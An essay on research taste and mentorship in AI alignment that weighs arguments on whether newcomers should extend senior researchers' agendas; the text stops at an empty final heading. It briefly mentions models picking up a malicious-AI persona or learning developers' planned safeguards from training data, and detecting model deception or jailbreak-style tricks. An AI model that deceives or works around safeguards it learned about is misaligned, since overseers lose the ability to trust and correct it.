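# Apprenticeship and research taste in AI alignment: does extending a senior researcher's agenda teach newcomers to choose problems?

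## What research taste is, and what it means to extend someone's agenda

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Newcomers must choose early on whether to take a problem from a senior researcher's list or pursue a question of their own, though sometimes a mentor makes that choice for them. One mentor from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offers places through MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers. The mentor will propose concrete projects, and applicants "should not expect to work on" their own research ideas.

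Some researchers think that people learn to choose good problems by working on a senior researcher's problems. Others think that a few years of this work fixes the senior researcher's view of the field in the newcomer's mind, including its blind spots.

### Research taste

The ability to choose good problems to work on is usually called research taste. Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, defined it in roughly those terms in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). The *Research Taste* entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, defines it more vaguely as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry.

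In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda (2025) defines taste much more broadly, to cover every decision in a project that has no obvious right answer. These decisions include which problem to choose, which odd results to chase and which to put down to noise, whether a planned experiment would settle anything, and which claim to put at the centre of the write-up. He counts gut feeling as part of taste, along with explicit knowledge of the field, a sense of which open questions matter, and enough conviction to keep going when results are bad. He warns that people tend to acquire this conviction well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it.

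This difference in scope rests on an empirical question about whether good judgement is a general skill. Nanda defines research taste broadly because he thinks it fairly general, so that getting better at one kind of decision often helps with the rest. If he is right, a newcomer who spends two years deciding which experiments to run on someone else's problem is also slowly learning to choose problems. If problem choice is mostly a separate skill, the same two years could produce an excellent experimenter who has barely practised it. Much of the dispute about apprenticeship depends on whether Nanda's view is correct, and he offers it as his own opinion, based on experience.

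Research taste is the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions, above all which problem to work on. Nanda divides it by how long a researcher waits for feedback. Researchers use tactical taste to choose experiments and interpret results, and they get feedback within minutes or days. Strategic taste is for choosing problems and directions, where feedback takes months or years.

The wait for feedback determines how much practice a researcher gets. Someone who runs one informative experiment each working day gets feedback on their tactical taste a couple of hundred times a year. For problem choice, Olah estimates a few times a year, which comes to perhaps fifteen over a five-year PhD. That feedback is also hard to interpret, because a project can fail through a poor idea, poor execution or bad luck. Asking a mentor is much faster, and both Olah and Nanda recommend it, but the mentor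 can only predict how an idea would turn out.

Neither side seems to doubt that people pick up tactical taste by working under someone experienced. The dispute concerns strategic taste.

### Agendas and their assumptions

LessWrong's *Research Agendas* describes an agenda as the areas that a person or group is working on, or would like others to work on. More fully, a research agenda is a connected set of problems together with the assumptions that make them seem worth solving. LessWrong's description omits these assumptions, which are the part people argue about. They form much of a researcher's framing, the background beliefs that determine which questions a researcher notices and which answers count.

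Sparse autoencoders are one example. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry will match one concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on the technique. It offers many well-defined problems that a newcomer could start on within days, such as designing a variant that reproduces the model's numbers more accurately without using more entries. But the hope behind the work was that the model contains some canonical set of true concepts for the dictionary to capture.

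In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of that team, wrote that they were unsure whether such concepts even exist. They had tested the dictionaries on the practical task of recognising harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests that used tricks not found in the training examples. A simple linear classifier working on the raw numbers did this almost perfectly. A classifier limited to one dictionary entry failed to fit even the training examples. One with about twenty entries fitted them but did distinctly worse than the simple classifier on the new tricks. The team kept sparse autoencoders as a tool for exploration and moved its main effort elsewhere, citing similarly disappointing results from other groups.

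Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's own retrospective, acknowledges how slowly this became clear. In the first six months or so, the researchers cleared some basic hurdles and found designs that improved the reconstruction scores, but they did not feel they had learned much about whether the approach would give them a readable account of a model. A newcomer on such a project could have had clear feedback every day on whether the score was rising, and almost no information about whether raising it was worth the time. Still, people inside the agenda designed the test and then changed course, so working on an agenda does not hide its assumptions permanently.

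These assumptions can stay invisible for quite a while, however. Olah reprints a remark by the researcher Preetum Nakkiran that people's big-picture research goals are "almost never written in papers". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field's agendas, does list the assumptions behind steering, which means altering a model's internal numbers while it runs. According to the survey, the work pays off only if several things are true, including that alignment is a superficial feature of a model and that the model learns concepts much like human ones. A student could publish several steering papers without forming an opinion on either assumption.

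Google DeepMind's retrospective describes how the team, after changing direction, listed the beliefs its new plan depends on, such as that research should pay off within about ten years. A newcomer who disagrees with the plan can at least see which of those beliefs they reject.

### What extending an agenda involves

Extending an agenda means working on a problem that follows from it and taking its assumptions as given. The DeepMind mentor at MATS gives guidance once a week and expects fellows, in teams of two or three, to run the experiments and settle low-level details mostly by themselves. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellows typically fix the scope of a project with their mentor in the early weeks. They then revise a research plan, check in regularly, sharpen their questions and methods, and present a poster at the end. Their daily work resembles ordinary research in that they constantly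 make tactical decisions, but they rarely make strategic ones, and they make those with others.

Newcomers can extend a senior researcher's agenda to different degrees. In Anthropic's fellowship, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor over four months. Fellows who join Anthropic's mentors through MATS can also pitch their own projects. Choosing from a list exercises strategic taste, but only over options someone else thought of. A fellow whose own pitch succeeds may still be extending the mentor's agenda, if the pitch succeeded because it fit that agenda.

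Newcomers work on a senior researcher's agenda in three main places: PhD programmes, safety teams inside AI companies, and fellowships. The PhD is the oldest of these, and students spend years under one advisor. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* recommends it as a way to become a "research lead", someone who generates and filters ideas and decides how to respond to results. It also counts the few people who can develop a compelling new agenda among the most valuable in the field. Olah describes PhDs that go less well, in which students bend their interests to suit their advisor and end up with compromises that make poor research. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind favoured working on company safety teams because they probably have the largest technical influence on how safe AI systems turn out to be. He thought research taste still matters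 there, even where demand is shifting towards software engineering. Among the fellowships, MATS alone has taken 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors in four years, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Its initial programme lasts twelve weeks. Applicants choose among streams, each led by one or more mentors "with a shared research agenda", so they pick an agenda before they pick a problem.

### Three rules about deference

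Deference means acting on another person's judgement in place of one's own. Three rules for newcomers mark out the dispute:

- always defer to experts;
- defer to experts for about three years, then trust your own intuitions;
- always trust your own intuitions.

Hardly anyone would defend the first as a rule for a whole career, because if everyone in a field followed it, the field would never get a new agenda. The second is close to Shah's (2021) advice in *FAQ* to people entering alignment, which is that junior researchers should generally defer to their advisor when choosing projects and should have more conviction as time passes. Geoffrey Hinton has offered beginners something like the third. He argued that if your intuitions are good, you should follow them whatever other people think, and if they are bad, you were not going to be a good researcher anyway.

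In practice people mix deference with independent thinking. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* warns that deference has many dangers but is often necessary. Shah argues that anyone who hopes to advance human knowledge needs a detailed view of their own, whatever the best way to form correct opinions may be. The two are compatible because deference is about what one does. A student can spend a year on the advisor's problem while suspecting it is the wrong one, and use the year to work out why.

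The three years are a rule of thumb. A newcomer's intuitions change during the period of deferring, as intended. The newcomer should trust those intuitions if they have improved, but they may instead have become copies of the mentor's. In that case, a researcher who starts trusting their own judgement in year four is still deferring without knowing it.

### Measuring taste

Telling those two outcomes apart would require measuring independent judgement, which is the ability to choose a good problem that one's mentor would not have chosen, and to say why. This is very hard to observe. Nobody records what the mentor would have chosen. It may take years to learn whether the problem was a good one, and a good choice can still fail through poor execution. Problems that nobody picked leave no results to compare with. All of this is harder in alignment because the field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning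 it has no agreed methods, standard problems or test of success, so two experts can disagree about whether a finished project was worth starting.

Asking researchers about their own development is of limited use. Suppose most people who finish a PhD think their first-year ideas were bad. They would think this if their judgement had improved, but also if they had absorbed their advisor's preferences and were judging the old ideas by them.

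MATS has tried a more direct approach, and applicants to its empirical track may now sit a standardised assessment of research taste. This seems workable for tactical questions, because a competent examiner can usually tell whether an experiment separates two hypotheses. Problem choice is harder to test because it requires an answer key, and in a field without agreed successes the key more or less has to come from experienced researchers, so an applicant with a better idea than any the examiners had thought of would probably lose marks for it.

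So people measure what they can count. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, and that the programme has an h-index of 37, meaning 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. About 80% of former fellows work in AI safety or security. These figures are good signs that fellows stay in the field and do work that others read. They provide almost no evidence about strategic taste, since in many streams the mentor proposed the problem.

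Researchers who study large numbers of scientific careers are in much the same position. They use citations, grants and prizes because these have been recorded for very large numbers of scientists over decades, while there is no comparable record of good judgement. Each is a usable measure of success with known flaws. A paper may collect citations because of a famous co-author. Grant panels consist largely of established researchers, who have to find a proposal sensible before they fund it. Prizes come late and go to so few people that they are of little use for assessing an ordinary apprentice. More importantly here, all three depend on the judgement of peers. If those peers share the mentor's framing, a whole community can score well while working on the wrong problems.

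Topic divergence, or how far an apprentice's published topics depart from the mentor's, is the obvious proxy for independence and can also be measured from databases, but it doesn't track assumptions. A student can change topics while keeping all of the mentor's assumptions, or overturn those assumptions without changing topics. Smith and colleagues gave up a central hope of the sparse autoencoder agenda, yet a measure based on topics would count what they wrote as more work on sparse autoencoders.

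## The case for starting inside a senior researcher's agenda

Nobody can measure strategic taste directly, so people who advise newcomers to start on a senior researcher's problems argue mostly from how learning works and from what they have seen students do. Their four arguments concern scarce feedback, tacit knowledge, base rates and the timing of independence. Some of these are better arguments for having a mentor than for working on the mentor's problem.

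### Scarce feedback

Nanda compares developing research intuition to training a neural network. A network starts out making poor guesses and improves by training on many examples paired with the right answers. For a researcher, the examples are decisions and the answers are how those decisions turned out. It takes months to find out whether a problem was a good choice, so a newcomer who learns only from their own projects gets very few of these answers.

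A mentor can provide answers much sooner than a student working alone could find them. Nanda compares doing research alone to slow reinforcement learning, in which a network gets a score for its actions, often without any sign of which action earned it. Nanda compares a mentor's advice to the labelled data used in supervised learning, where every example comes with the correct answer according to someone who knows. A student who asks a mentor whether an idea is promising can get an answer the same afternoon, usually with reasons.

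He also has a procedure for getting more out of each label. Suppose a student has found a surprising result and has two weeks to spend on it. They could check whether it holds in a second model or look for its cause in the first. Before asking the mentor, the student predicts which option the mentor will recommend and why, then compares the prediction with the answer. If the mentor recommends the other option, the student tries to find out what the mentor was relying on that the student lacked, which might be a fact about the models, a rule of thumb or a different view of what the project is for. Finally, the student repeats the mentor's argument in their own words and asks what they have missed, more than once if necessary. Nanda finds that this paraphrasing often exposes misunderstandings, and he considers it one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

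The prediction step is easy to skip, but much of the benefit comes from it. Most advice sounds sensible once someone has given it, so a student who never commits to a guess beforehand could agree with the mentor for a year without discovering where their own judgement differs.

All of this assumes the mentor's labels are mostly right, because a network trained on wrong labels learns the errors too. Nanda says only that his own intuitive recommendations have a decent hit rate, and that experienced researchers are often very good at this but not flawless. A student can check a mentor's advice about which experiment to run by running it, but nobody can tell for a long time whether a problem was worth spending a year on. The student may absorb dozens of labels before the first outcome arrives. Paraphrasing helps a bit, because a student who knows the mentor's reasons can notice when one of them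 depends on an assumption the student doesn't share.

This is also an argument for having a mentor, but it doesn't quite justify working on the mentor's agenda, since a student could do Nanda's exercise on a project of their own. Still, a mentor's feedback is probably more accurate on topics they know well, and mentors have more reason to keep giving it when the results matter to their own work.

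The 2022 post *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* applies the same idea to graduate school. Its author was doing a PhD mainly for the "hundreds of labelled good research decisions", but doubted that most students get them. The author estimated that a PhD has about a 70% chance of improving someone's taste if the advisor has good taste and is available, and about a 20% chance if one knows nothing about the advisor. In the comments, Shah put both figures at about 95%, at least for someone who goes to Berkeley straight from a bachelor's or master's degree, but he was only estimating whether taste improves at all, which is a low bar.

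To explain his number, Shah suggested that PhD students also learn from talking often with each other and from quickly trying lots of ideas. Students can do both without a good advisor and without working on an advisor's agenda. If he is right, some of what looks like the effect of apprenticeship may come from spending years among other researchers. The post's author suggested asking people who were undecided about a PhD offer to let chance decide, but called this idea "slow and daft" and invited readers to think of something better.

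### Tacit knowledge

A label contains only what the mentor can put into words. The argument from tacit knowledge is that much of a researcher's skill can't be put into words, so newcomers have to learn it by working alongside someone who has it.

The classic statement comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reprints the key passage from his book *Personal Knowledge*. An apprentice watches the master and tries to imitate him, trusting his methods without being able to explain why they work. The apprentice unconsciously learns the rules of the craft this way, including some that even the master could not state.

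In a 1962 paper, Polanyi explained how someone can use a rule without knowing it. When people attend to one thing, they rely on their awareness of many others, and they may be unsure what those are or not know at all. For example, an experienced researcher might look at a graph and feel that something is wrong with it. The researcher is focused on the result, but the feeling comes from details of the graph and from years of looking at similar ones, so the researcher may not know what to say if a student asks what gave it away. The student can still learn to spot bad graphs by looking at many of them with the researcher and noticing which ones make the researcher frown.

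Polanyi accepted that an apprentice has to copy first and can judge only later, if at all, because nobody can evaluate a rule that nobody has stated. He called this submitting to authority, and he thought the hidden rules were available only to someone who surrendered "to that extent uncritically" to imitating another person. This supports the worry that apprentices absorb their mentors' blind spots. But Polanyi evidently thought that people could learn the art by imitation and still choose their own problems. Times Higher Education quotes him describing a scientist who applies the maxims of the art "in his own original way to the problems of his own choice".

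In *The Apprentice Experiment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) made a similar argument about what he called illegible skills. These are so ingrained that a teacher might not notice them or think them worth mentioning, which makes them unlikely to end up in a textbook. He thought students learn them most easily by watching the teacher, trying the skill themselves and getting feedback, ideally every day.

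Wentworth thought only some of the benefits of mentoring require a mentor. A mentor can warn a student that a project is heading for a familiar dead end, but the student would probably have found out eventually, after wasting some months. For that kind of help, a mentor is a faster substitute for books and practice. But he thought one-to-one mentoring was basically the only way to learn illegible skills.

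*The Apprentice Experiment* also argues for training people instead of trying to select those who already have the skills. Suppose a job requires five unrelated skills and one applicant in ten has each of them. Only one applicant in 100,000 will have all five. Each further skill multiplies the number of applicants needed by ten, whereas teaching it adds only the time that skill takes to learn. Wentworth thought that poorly understood problems, with alignment as a prime example, need people with many skills at once. The calculation assumes that the skills are teachable and that learning one doesn't make another harder to learn.

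Wentworth originally planned to have his apprentice practise mostly on problems outside alignment, which he considered a difficult field to practise in, so he was not arguing for extending the mentor's agenda. He later concluded that he should have assigned problems early and left problem choice until later.

The argument from tacit knowledge depends on the master's hidden rules being good ones. Bad habits pass on just as easily, and neither person may notice. It also depends on the apprentice being present when the master uses the skill. This is difficult for strategic taste, because a mentor has usually chosen the problem before the newcomer arrives. A fellow who talks to their mentor once a week might see the mentor react to thirty graphs over a summer and never see them weigh one problem against another. The fellow would pick up a good deal of tactical taste but very little of the judgement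 that produced the project. Mentors could fix this fairly easily by letting apprentices watch them decide what to work on next, including which ideas they reject.

### Base rates

In 2021 Toby Shevlane, who was finishing a PhD in AI governance, told early-career researchers that 80 to 100% of their project ideas were bad. By a project idea he meant a topic with an initial framing of the problem and some promising arguments or results. Jan Kulveit objected that some young researchers have great ideas and should pursue them, but Shah sided with Shevlane. He thought that more than 95% of incoming PhD students in AI at Berkeley had bad project ideas, even though the programme is very selective. He also predicted that over 80% of those who had finished the PhD would consider their initial ideas significantly worse than their later ones.

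Shah offered these only as his own estimates. His FAQ has a more direct comparison, also from his own experience: "I very rarely see a first year's research intuitions beat a professor's". He had seen it happen more often with students in their fourth year or later.

Shah gave three main reasons why newcomers' ideas tend to be bad. Newcomers don't know about existing work, so they may propose something already tried. They misinterpret the field's goal, so they may solve a problem whose solution wouldn't help anyone. And they lack the intuitions that come from hands-on experience, so they can't tell which plans will fail in practice. He thought good intuition or strong armchair reasoning could very rarely make up for missing knowledge.

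If his estimate is about right, a newcomer's confidence in an idea is weak evidence for it. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 newcomers have a good idea, and 80% of those 50 feel sure about their idea, compared with 40% of the other 950. Then 40 people are sure and right, and 380 are sure and wrong. Someone who feels sure has less than a 10% chance of being right, even though people with good ideas are twice as likely to feel sure. The 80% and 40% are made up, but the conclusion holds unless confidence is much more closely correlated with quality than in this example.

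However, a count of bad ideas gives every idea the same weight. If a few unusual people produce most of the important work, advice that suits 95% of newcomers could still harm the field. Another participant in the discussion asked Shah for an estimate weighted by how good the researchers turned out to be. He guessed that the share was still over 50%, and probably over 80%, but said that this was much harder to tell and that he didn't have enough data. He also guessed that even the best people started out with bad ideas.

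Shah's comparison of first-years with fourth-years also has a weakness, because the two groups don't have the same chances to test their own ideas. First-years mostly work on what their advisors suggest, so their ideas seldom get a proper trial. By the fourth year, students run more of their own projects and have more chances to prove a professor wrong. These extra chances could explain some of the improvement Shah saw, though probably not all of it, since knowledge of past work and hands-on experience clearly do grow over four years. His observations can't separate the two effects.

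His reasons also support a mentor's agenda less than the headline figure suggests. A newcomer can learn about existing work by reading, and can ask several people what the field is trying to achieve. Hands-on experience takes months, but almost any competent project provides it. The advantage of a mentor's problem is a quick start on something that probably isn't in the bad 95%, assuming that far fewer than 95% of the mentor's ideas are bad.

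### Deference as a stage

After the three years or so of deference that Shah recommends, researchers are supposed to hold strong beliefs, even against expert consensus. When faced with the worry that deferring would hold back a future Geoffrey Hinton, he said he couldn't see why trusting one's intuitions from the beginning would be obviously better, even for such a person. On this view, a brilliant newcomer loses at most a few years and gains knowledge they would have needed anyway. Richard Ngo similarly argues in *AGI safety career advice* that senior researchers with hands-on experience may be able to think mainly about high-level solutions, but that junior researchers who plan to do so will predictably drift away from useful work.

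Shevlane advised newcomers to think of themselves as entrepreneurs whose product is research and whose customers are the wider research community, and to judge what is worth making mainly by senior people's reactions. Ideally, someone senior would tell them what to work on, but he expected this to be rare because it takes senior people's time and they don't want to give their best ideas to someone who might execute them badly. Failing that, he suggested that newcomers write down at least ten project ideas and ask a more experienced person to rank the best few. He also recommended extending existing lines of research, going wherever an experienced researcher was willing to supervise, and taking on laborious empirical work that established people had no time for; for his own PhD, he interviewed about forty AI researchers.

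A newcomer learns more from showing a mentor a list of ten ideas than from pitching one. A single idea tends to get polite interest, which is almost useless as feedback. If the mentor picks the best three of ten in order, the newcomer learns the result of 24 comparisons between pairs of ideas in one conversation. Writing the list also gives them practice in coming up with problems, which they wouldn't get if the mentor simply assigned one.

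Shevlane's own career supports his advice in one case and complicates it in another. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, he spent a day cataloguing AI researchers' negative reactions on Twitter. Colleagues were surprisingly excited by the result, and it grew into a case study for his PhD. Later he floated an early version of an idea about giving people controlled access to AI systems and got a lukewarm response. He started writing the paper anyway, and people became excited once they saw a draft. He explains that he had more experience by then and could trust his ideas slightly more, which fits the view that following the advice is an early stage in a researcher's career. But people's first reaction was a poor guide to their later one, and a first-year student following his advice would probably have dropped the idea.

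Shah agreed with most of this and thought it applied at least to technical AI safety, whereas Shevlane himself was unsure whether it held outside governance. But Shah would not advise anyone to take a project idea from a senior person and then work on it alone, because he thought it important that the senior person keep giving feedback. He also acknowledged that many students stay too deferential throughout their PhDs. The deferential stage therefore doesn't reliably end by itself, and the advice to defer for three years includes no way to end it. According to a machine-generated abstract of Shah's FAQ, it is also relatively uncommon for people to move from research helper roles, in which they carry out other people's projects, to research lead roles. If that is accurate, newcomers who take helper jobs have particular reason not to assume that independence will come with time.

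Shah's recent statements do little to change this view. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours published the following June, he urged outside researchers who want an AI company to use their work to talk to someone there before starting. This resembles Shevlane's advice about customers, but its purpose is to get the work adopted, and Shah accepted that people do research for other reasons too. His team's shift towards hiring implementers reduces that team's demand for strategic taste, but has little bearing on how newcomers acquire it.

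One of Shah's examples makes deference look riskier, though he used it to argue against binding safety commitments by companies. He told 80,000 Hours that two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding more alignment research to models' training data, so that the models would be better at helping with such research. The prevailing opinion had since more or less reversed, and people now preferred to filter this material out, partly because a model might pick up the persona of a malicious AI from it, and partly because it could reveal the safeguards that developers planned to use. Shah would have a newcomer defer for about two or three years. A student who adopted the expert view at the start of that period and then stopped checking could have ended up with an opinion that the experts had given up. This is a good reason for his condition about continual feedback, since a mentor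 who changes their mind can at least tell the student.

### When a newcomer should overrule an expert

An example in Shah's FAQ seems to contradict his advice. Bob wants to get into alignment and asks Alice, an expert whose judgement he trusts, what is most valuable to work on. She says it is probably robustness, which means getting neural networks to behave reliably on unusual or hostile inputs. Shah thinks Bob should then spend some time working out how a solution to robustness would reduce the risk from AI. Bob may conclude that impact regularisation, which penalises an AI system for having large effects on its surroundings, is more valuable. In that case, Shah says, Bob should work on impact regularisation, since progress on robustness is probably not fifty times as valuable.

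The figure of fifty presumably reflects how much more progress Bob would make on a problem whose purpose he understands. The value of his work is roughly the problem's importance multiplied by his progress on it. If he would make fifty times as much progress on impact regularisation, Alice's suggestion is better only if robustness is more than fifty times as important. So Bob could be right to turn it down even if Alice is right that robustness matters more.

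A participant in the discussion pointed out that Shah is telling Bob, a newcomer, not to defer. Shah replied that the major difference is that Alice has about five minutes for Bob, while the senior researchers in Shevlane's advice together spend at least several hours on a newcomer.

The reply is reasonable, mainly because Alice could use the extra time to do more than name a topic. In several hours she can explain why she thinks robustness matters, listen to Bob's objections and correct his plan when the first results come in. By then Bob may understand robustness well enough to make good progress on it, and he is no longer simply taking her word that it matters. A fellow who meets a mentor every week for three months is in roughly that position. Someone who works alone on a problem from a published list gets even less of the expert's time than the five minutes Bob got, and by Shah's reasoning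 should probably follow their own view of what is worth doing.

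## The case that extending an agenda entrenches the mentor's framing

Critics of this kind of training tend to conflate the claim that apprentices keep working on their mentor's topics with the claim that they lose the ability to judge whether those topics are worth working on. Keeping a topic can be harmless, since the mentor may have chosen well and a researcher with good judgement can leave when it stops being productive. Losing that judgement would be much worse, because a few years of deference would then never lead to independence. The critics have better evidence that apprentices keep their mentor's topics than that they lose this judgement.

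### Question substitution

Kulveit, who objected to Shevlane's advice in 2021, thought deference was particularly dangerous when nobody is an expert on the newcomer's question but many people are experts on a nearby one. PhD programmes and supervisors exist for the nearby question, so the newcomer works on that instead. For example, a student might want to know whether people could trust an AI system much more capable than themselves. They might end up measuring how often current chatbots refuse harmful requests, because that problem has a benchmark and someone to supervise it. The measurements may be useful, but they do little to answer the original question.

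Kulveit illustrated this with a story about physics. He guessed that much of the foundation of quantum information theory, which studies how quantum systems can store and process information, could have appeared much earlier. On his account, many young physicists over several decades wondered what quantum mechanics implies about the world and disliked the standard answers. Senior people told them that the subject was a distasteful mix of physics and philosophy, and that they should "shut up and calculate". They did, and eventually they came to enjoy hard integrals for particle scattering and to think that only fools spent time on deep questions that needed no more than high-school algebra.

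Shah said this sounded like a just-so story and mostly declined to discuss it because he didn't know enough about the area to evaluate it. His criticism seems fair. Kulveit named no physicist who gave up on the question, and the field could have been slow for other reasons, such as physicists having little cause to think about computation. Kulveit also picked the example knowing how it turned out. Senior physicists may have talked students out of dozens of other questions that were a waste of time.

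Shah did accept the general worry. He agreed that a newcomer shouldn't defer to anyone if there are no relevant experts, though he would still consider spending a couple of years on research in an unrelated area and then coming back. He was confused about how people lose the question that first drove them, and couldn't imagine it happening to him. He thought they sometimes drop it for a good reason, because they realise the question was confused, but often they seem to pick up the surrounding culture and forget it.

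Shah's plan works only if the student remembers to return to the original question. One who does loses a couple of years but comes back with better skills. A student who forgets will probably never be reminded, because work on the nearby question keeps leading to new problems and papers. Question substitution can therefore explain why people stay on their mentors' topics, but their judgement could still be intact.

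### Overwritten taste

Kulveit's argument about judgement starts from a premise Shah would accept, that most people can retrain their intuitions a lot in about three years. But training pulls a newcomer's intuitions towards the expert's whether or not the expert's are better. Someone who arrived with better taste than the expert could leave with worse taste, and would then judge the change by that worse taste. Kulveit expected that a large fraction of his quantum physicists, if asked in the fourth year of their PhDs, would have endorsed their move from foolish young questions to serious, publishable work.

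The survey of Berkeley graduates that Shah imagined could give the same result whether the graduates' judgement had improved or they had merely absorbed their advisors' preferences, because in either case they would think poorly of their early ideas.

Kulveit suggested instead asking graduates whether they wished they had spent more time on problems from senior people and less on their own ideas. Shah agreed that this question was better targeted, but thought it was so complicated that the answers would be rather random. He also pointed out that students who had been too deferential might correctly wish they had explored more, which wouldn't make Shevlane's advice wrong. He predicted that few graduates would say their first-year ideas had been good and that they would have had more impact by ignoring their advisor. The exceptions might be people who had slogged through a project they hated,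 which he thought was more about motivation.

Kulveit's question is still open to his own objection, though. Graduates would answer it using the taste they acquired during the PhD, so someone who had fully absorbed their advisor's view would probably wish they had listened sooner. It is more informative when a graduate thinks the advisor was wrong about what mattered, because that would be unlikely if the PhD had completely overwritten their taste, although a grudge could also explain the answer.

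A researcher's approval of their training is therefore weak evidence that the training was good, but the argument provides no evidence that the training did damage. Someone whose taste had been completely overwritten couldn't report it, so the claim that this happens is almost as hard to support as to refute. Shah conceded that overwriting was a possible risk, but he would still bet pretty strongly against any particular junior researcher's intuition being better than the expert's. If he is right, overwriting mostly replaces worse intuitions with better ones.

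A milder case appears in the *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, which Andrew Ng conducted for his online course on deep learning. Ng, who used to lead Google's AI research group Google Brain, told Hinton that because of his influence, he had put a lot of work on the group's first project into unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in data without labelled answers. Hinton replied, "I may have misled you." Supervised learning had produced the results over the previous ten years or so. Hinton's taste had steered Ng's work for a while, and both men could see this afterwards. But both still thought unsupervised learning was very promising in the long run, and ten years of results from supervised learning couldn't show whether they were stubborn or early. Ng was also running a research group at the time, and a first-year student would have had much less experience to weigh against Hinton's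 opinion.

### Unexamined assumptions

The most detailed criticism of deference within alignment comes from a researcher who writes as TsviBT and spent about a decade on what he considers the hard part of the problem. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he tells newcomers to assume that they are already deferring on many important questions. He worries most about background questions that determine what a person investigates. One might be whether we can learn much about far more capable models from experiments on today's. People often go for years without examining such questions, he writes, and are then "too stuck into a research life under those assumptions".

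A researcher can be stuck on an agenda without having had their taste overwritten. By year five, they have skills, collaborators and a reputation that would lose value if a central assumption turned out to be false. They might see the flaw clearly and still have good personal reasons to carry on. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah describes a similar pattern, in which many researchers start on a problem more by circumstance than by choice and then find it hard to move on.

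TsviBT explains in *Dangers of deference* (2022) why borrowed opinions are hard to revise. Someone who takes an opinion on trust doesn't get the details that produced it. Suppose a mentor believes, largely because of two experiments, that researchers will be able to detect deception by reading a model's internal numbers. If one experiment fails to replicate, the mentor will become less confident. A student who learned only the conclusion may hear about the failure and not realise that it matters. TsviBT also thinks that people who expect to defer anyway look for less information, since nothing they find will change what they do.

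Apprentices can even adopt beliefs that the mentor doesn't hold. According to TsviBT, people who defer to someone tend to watch what that person does and infer the beliefs that would explain it. A student whose mentor has spent four years on one method may conclude that the mentor considers it the most promising, when the mentor worked on it because they had a grant for it. The student's framing would then be cruder than the mentor's, and the mentor might not recognise it.

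TsviBT uses himself as an example in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). In about 2016 he was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. When people asked why, he said it would clarify what kinds of agent are possible, which would eventually help people set an AI system's values. He now wishes he had answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and he knew some maths. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the earliest and most influential writers on the danger from advanced AI.

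TsviBT still thinks his original explanation was true, which makes the example more worrying. He had chosen his topic mainly because of someone else, but he could still give a respectable argument for it. Anyone who tested his independence by asking him to justify the topic would have wrongly concluded that he had chosen it independently.

He thinks the same thing happened across the field. So many people deferred to Yudkowsky that they made the same mistakes, in particular putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build artificial general intelligence. Wei Dai, who had argued against several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements at the time, replied that anyone planning a career in the field could have become an expert on these questions first. He asked whether they hadn't because they were too young, because people naturally want to defer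 to someone, or because an organisation founded by Yudkowsky was paying them. TsviBT agreed that wanting to defer is human nature, but said that being paid had made him feel more obliged not to defer.

He also recalled telling dozens of relative newcomers, between roughly 2016 and 2019, to stop trying so hard to defer. Around that time, he was himself working on decision theory largely because of Yudkowsky. His case supports the claim that newcomers take their topics from senior figures, even when they know the danger of deferring. It counts somewhat against the claim that they lose their judgement, since he eventually recognised his own deference and criticised it in public. However, he is only one person, and people who never recognise their deference don't write posts about it.

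TsviBT also argues that the most important problems in alignment tend to be illegible, meaning that it is hard to explain them or to show progress on them, so they attract less funding, fewer jobs and less mentorship. If newcomers go where they can find supervision, as Shevlane advised, they will work on the problems that have supervisors, which could distort the field without changing anyone's mind. TsviBT would rather someone openly decide not to make the sacrifices that working on the hard parts requires than take an "adjacent-adjacent job" and persuade themselves that it addresses those parts.

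Whether this is a distortion depends on which problems are important. TsviBT believes that most of what people call alignment research is not building towards an understanding of how to align a very capable AI system, though some of it is good and useful. He compares the current state of the field to ancient Greeks who want to reach the Moon and start drawing nicer sketches of it. He warns that his advice is not a consensus view and that he gives no evidence or justification for it. Someone who thinks that experiments on current models are the best available route would say that supervisors are mostly working on the right problems.

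He has tried informally to get around the problem by suggesting to perhaps ten people that they take a job or other position and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. He isn't sure this has worked for anyone, except possibly a few people, including himself, who ended up at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation. At least some of them had unrelated positions at the time, such as ordinary software jobs. He guesses that most people adopt the opinions of wherever they work, or lose the motivation or spare time they would need, but he calls this speculation. If he is right, a job on someone else's alignment agenda could be worse for independent thinking than an unrelated job, but his evidence can't establish this because it comes from about ten people whose results he mostly doesn't know.

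Shah agrees with much of this. He thinks that people who work on a topic naturally form a view of that topic, such as the difficulties of training AI systems on human feedback, but don't automatically form a view of the overall risk from AI and how to reduce it. He formed his own mainly through months of reading, thinking and talking with other junior PhD students, and says his projects at the time were mostly irrelevant to it. But he also considers it pretty reasonable for someone to choose an area by deference and then develop a detailed view of that area only. TsviBT would presumably say that this leaves the most important question unexamined. A researcher who followed Shah's suggestion could become an excellent judge of problems within interpretability without ever developing a real opinion, or the ability to form one, on whether interpretability matters.

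### Lost outliers

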